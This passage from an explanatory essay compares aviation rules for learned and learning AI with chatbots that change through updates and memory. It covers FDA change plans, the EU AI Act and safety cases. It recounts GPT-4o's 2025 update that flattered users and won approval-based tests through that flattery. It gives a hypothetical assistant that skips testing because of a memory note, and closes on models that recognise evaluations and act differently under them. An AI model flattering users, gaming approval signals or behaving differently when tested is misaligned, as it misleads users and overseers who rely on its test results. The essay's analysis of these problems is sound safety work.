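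Wear is harder to handle centrally because each aircraft ages differently. A network trained on the whole fleet learns the average aircraft and may not fit any individual aircraft very well. But wear is usually slow, so a technician could measure the drift during maintenance and set a correction within a range the developer has already assured, while the network stays frozen.

Damage is the strongest case for learning in flight, because a later software update can't help an aircraft whose tail has just jammed. Developers can simulate many kinds of failure beforehand and prepare a fixed controller for them, but they can't do this for damage that nobody thought to simulate.

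An emergency-only learning system might therefore be worth having even if it performs poorly by normal standards, because the alternative may be a crash. But it must stay inactive on a healthy aircraft. Suppose such damage happens once in 100 million flights and the system would save half of those aircraft, preventing one crash in 200 million flights. If it switches on by mistake and causes a crash more often than that, the airline is safer without it. Its developer would need strong evidence about how the system activates as well as how it learns, and such rates are too low for testing alone to provide that evidence.

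## Applying the distinction to continually updated AI systems

General-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and coding assistants, change far more often than aircraft software. The FAA wrote its definitions for aircraft and has not applied them to these systems, so the classifications in this table are inferences based on whether the designer directly controls the algorithm.

| What changes | Example | Class by the FAA's test |
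|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces a hosted model with a new version | A chatbot switches to a newer model overnight | Learned |
| The weights stay fixed, but the developer changes the system prompt or tools | A coding assistant gains the ability to delete files | Learned, with each change counting as a new version |
| The weights stay fixed, but memory accumulates across sessions | An assistant saves notes about a user and reads them later | Neither fits well |
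| The weights train automatically on live use | A model updates itself after every conversation | Learning |

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can replace it for everyone at once. In November 2026, for example, Google replaced Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 4 Neon in its Gemini app (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*). Users may notice that the app behaves differently, but the model did not learn in service.

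An AI model can change without getting a new name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. An aircraft developer would have to give each update its own identifier.

Updates can cause trouble for a company that builds on someone else's model. If an airline's booking assistant always uses the provider's latest version, each update changes the assistant before the airline has tested it. The airline can avoid this by staying on one dated version, if the provider offers that, and testing the next one before switching.

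A developer can add a tool or change the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation, without changing the model's weights. Either change can still make earlier safety evidence misleading. For example, a coding assistant that wrongly suggests deleting a folder is a nuisance, but if it is given a tool for deleting folders, the same mistake could destroy someone's work. The developer therefore has to reassess the whole product after such a change, even though the model is the same.

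### Memory that accumulates

Suppose a developer tests a coding assistant with fixed weights and an empty memory. On Monday, a user tells it to skip some slow tests just this once, and the assistant saves a note that the user prefers to skip tests. On Friday, it reads the note and installs a change without testing it. The developer released no update in between, but the assistant now does something it would not have done on Monday.

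The model is fixed, but its answers depend on both the request and a memory that each session can change. If engineers define the AI system as the model alone, the memory is another input and the system is learned AI. If they define it as the whole product, its answer to the same request can change with experience, which looks like learning AI. The FAA describes learning AI as having learning mechanisms in "the AI system itself," which slightly favors the broader definition, but the agency was not writing about this case.

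Ordinary software stores data too. A flight computer tracks the remaining fuel, and nobody calls that learning, because engineers specified which values it can store and what the program does with them. But a free-text note can contain almost anything, including what amounts to a new instruction.

How to classify a system with memory depends on how far the memory can change its behavior. If a product stores only the user's language and preferred units, the developer can test every combination and treat the product as learned AI with settings. Thirty yes-or-no preferences have more than a billion combinations, and free text has no practical limit. Tests with an empty memory can therefore miss problems. OpenAI found that user memory sometimes made ChatGPT more sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree), though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

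Still, memory is easier to control than weights that change. People can read the assistant's notes, and deleting them returns it to the state the developer tested. The developer can also test the assistant with its memory full, limit the memory's size, and prevent notes from overriding certain rules. With enough of these limits, memory resembles the capped camera correction more than a network that retrains itself.

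### Learning from users and learning in service

A model trained on feedback from its users can still be learned AI. In 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as one of its training signals. But its engineers trained a candidate model, evaluated it and then released it, so the result was learned AI by the FAA's test.

The leading chatbots of late 2026 still seem to work this way, with developers releasing new weights in distinct versions. Public release announcements can't rule out unannounced changes between versions, or continuously learning models inside the companies. When deployed assistants change during use, it is probably more often through memory than through updates to their weights.

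Some products are closer to the boundary between learned and learning AI. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes coding software, described retraining its autocomplete model on whether users accepted its suggestions and releasing new versions several times a day. If the company decides on each release, this is learned AI with very frequent updates. The classification is less clear if software trains, tests and releases every version with nobody involved. The weights still change outside the user's computer, but the designer no longer controls each version directly. The FAA's definitions do not settle whether controlling the release software is enough for the system to count as learned AI.

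### Testing every version at the current pace

Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes a slower but still rapid series of smaller models. These were not all successive versions of one product, and the pace was uneven. Google had expected to release its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but still had not done so by early September.

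Collins Aerospace spent more than a year with the FAA on one small advisory network. At its autumn pace, Google would release about two dozen models in that time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Collins and the FAA were also working out the method, so a second network should take less time.

The number of tests is a smaller obstacle for a chatbot than for an aircraft. At its highest effort setting, Neon costs $6.44 and takes about 21 minutes per task on the main index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. At that rate, the 3,000 failure-free tests needed to support a 0.1% failure limit would cost about $19,000 and take about 10.5 hours if run 100 at a time. A developer could easily repeat that every two weeks. A limit of one in a million would take three million tests and cost about $19 million per version, which is expensive but not unreasonable for a large company.

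A low failure rate can still mean many failures. A chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day and fails in 0.1% of them has 100,000 failures a day. How bad that is depends on the kind of failure, so a clumsy sentence and dangerous medical advice should not be counted equally in testing.

Failures are also harder to define. Engineers can measure how far a runway network's estimate is from the aircraft's true position, but they have no such measurement for a reply to someone who asks whether to quit a job. Developers can use another model to judge replies, but it may share the tested model's faults, and expert review takes time. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time to study models before release.

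### An update that passed its tests

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how version-by-version testing can fail at an AI company. OpenAI combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. It tested many of these changes separately, then evaluated the combined model.

The evaluation included automated tests of math, coding, chat and personality, and safety tests that concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experts also talked to the model, and a small share of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how two versions perform with real users. OpenAI decided to launch the model after the automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like it, although some of the experts had said its behavior felt slightly off.

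The rollout ran from April 24 to April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. The new signal based on users' ratings probably contributed, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

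A traceability check, which aviation uses to link each requirement to a test, might have exposed one of the gaps. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before deployment specifically measured it. The check would not have guaranteed a good test, but someone would have had to explain why there was none.

The A/B test had a different weakness, because users' approval was part of both the training signal and the evidence for release. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery could therefore do well on the test because it flattered users. This is similar to three copies of one runway network agreeing on the wrong position.

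OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because the old version still existed and OpenAI knew how it behaved. If every user's copy had been learning separately, there would have been no single version to restore.

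Under the FAA's logic, the emergency prompt change was also a new version, and assuring its safety before release could have taken much longer than a weekend. A fast correction is valuable when a fault is already harming people, but it can't undo earlier harm or replace testing where the first failure could kill someone.

OpenAI concluded afterward that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch." It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, and introduce an optional early testing phase for some updates.

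### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, takes a middle course between approving every version and approving the learning itself. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022.

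The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out a three-part plan in which the manufacturer describes the planned changes, specifies how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The August 2025 version keeps these parts. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach.

A hypothetical hospital monitor shows how a plan works. The monitor warns nurses when an adult patient's blood pressure is about to fall dangerously. It catches 950 of 1,000 dangerous episodes in testing and gives ten false alarms per ward each day. The manufacturer wants to reduce the false alarms by retraining the model on data from more hospitals.

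Under the plan, the manufacturer will use the same signals and the same kind of patients. Each new version must detect at least 950 of 1,000 new episodes from hospitals that supplied no training data and give fewer false alarms than the original.

- A version that catches 955 episodes with seven false alarms a day passes. The manufacturer can release it without returning to the FDA.
- A version that catches 930 with only four false alarms fails, even if nurses would prefer it.
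- A version for children is outside the plan, however well it performs, because the FDA authorized the monitor for adults.

Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. Otherwise, a manufacturer whose new version missed too many episodes could lower the requirement. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers the labeling and quality-system duties that continue to apply.

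The FDA will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically. If this happened inside the device, it would be learning AI in the FAA's terms. The FDA suggests that manufacturers define guardrails for such updates. For example, the hospital monitor might adjust its own alarm threshold between two values that the manufacturer has tested. The plan also has to state whether every device will receive the same change or each hospital's devices may adapt separately, and what local conditions would justify separate adaptation.

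Another rule limits gradual drift. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. The modified version becomes a valid comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

These plans could be a model for the cheaper aircraft updates Durand hoped for. The FAA could agree in advance to let a developer retrain a runway network on more night images and release it if it passes specified new tests. The developer would still have to pay for the tests. This approach would also be much less useful for learning AI until someone can build an automatic test reliable enough for the regulator to trust. Experience with learning devices was limited when the FDA issued its 2024 guidance, as Healthcare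 Dive reported that AI devices then on the market were "locked" and could not adapt.

The approach fits general-purpose models less well. The FDA asks that planned changes be few, specific and verifiable by the manufacturer, and that the device keep its intended use. A new chatbot version may write better code, remember more about its users and answer medical questions differently, all at once. A plan might cover monthly updates to a model's knowledge, but it is unlikely to cover a new model with abilities that nobody predicted.

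Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must have it assessed again after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Act therefore allows the kind of learning that EASA proposes to rule out in certified aviation for now. For many high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, whereas the FDA reviews each plan for such changes.

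### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers usually write one before release. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues propose a partly automated system, using methods from self-driving cars, to help developers revise the case as the AI changes.

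Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, citing a success rate below 5% in test attacks. A new version succeeds in 12%. The software marks the claim and every conclusion that depends on it as unsupported, and the developer must either add a safeguard or withhold the version. This works much like a change impact analysis, except that it follows links between arguments and evidence instead of between requirements and code.

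It could also help with memory or learning in service, because a monitor can supply new evidence between releases. But *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes serious practical problems. Live systems can produce more evidence than people can handle, and updating the argument automatically is computationally complex. Developers also lack common standards for the tools and for deciding which live data to trust.

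A more basic limit is that the software can only recheck claims that somebody has included. A safety case for GPT-4o with no claim about sycophancy would have remained intact during the April update.

### Limits of the comparison with aviation

A safety assessment requires engineers to list what a system does and how it could fail. They can do this for a runway network, but nobody can write a complete list for a chatbot that people use for homework, tax questions and coping with grief. The comparison works better for a product that uses a general-purpose model for one job, such as sorting maintenance reports, because its developer can define the job and block other uses.

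The range of operating conditions is also much harder to define. An airline can choose not to use a runway network at airports with unfamiliar lights, but a chatbot's users can enter anything, and some of them try to make it fail. Random testing therefore provides weaker evidence of safety. If one request in a million defeats a model's safeguards, random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker can search for it and publish it for thousands of others to use.

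Aviation also has a regulator that can refuse approval. No regulator had to approve the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI alone weighed its testers' doubts against the favorable numbers. Even a good version-by-version process offers limited protection if only the company that wants to release a product can stop the release.

A frozen model may still behave differently in use than it did in testing. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained fixed software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The company's engineers designed this behavior deliberately, but an AI model may come to recognize tests without anyone intending it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that models have become better at recognizing tests as they have become more capable, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is a particularly clear example.

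Recognizing a test does not necessarily change the result. Anthropic audited its models for cases where it did, using tools that examine their internal activity. As cheema notes, 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe. Without that estimate, a developer can't tell how far a frozen model's test results apply to ordinary use, however many tests it passes.
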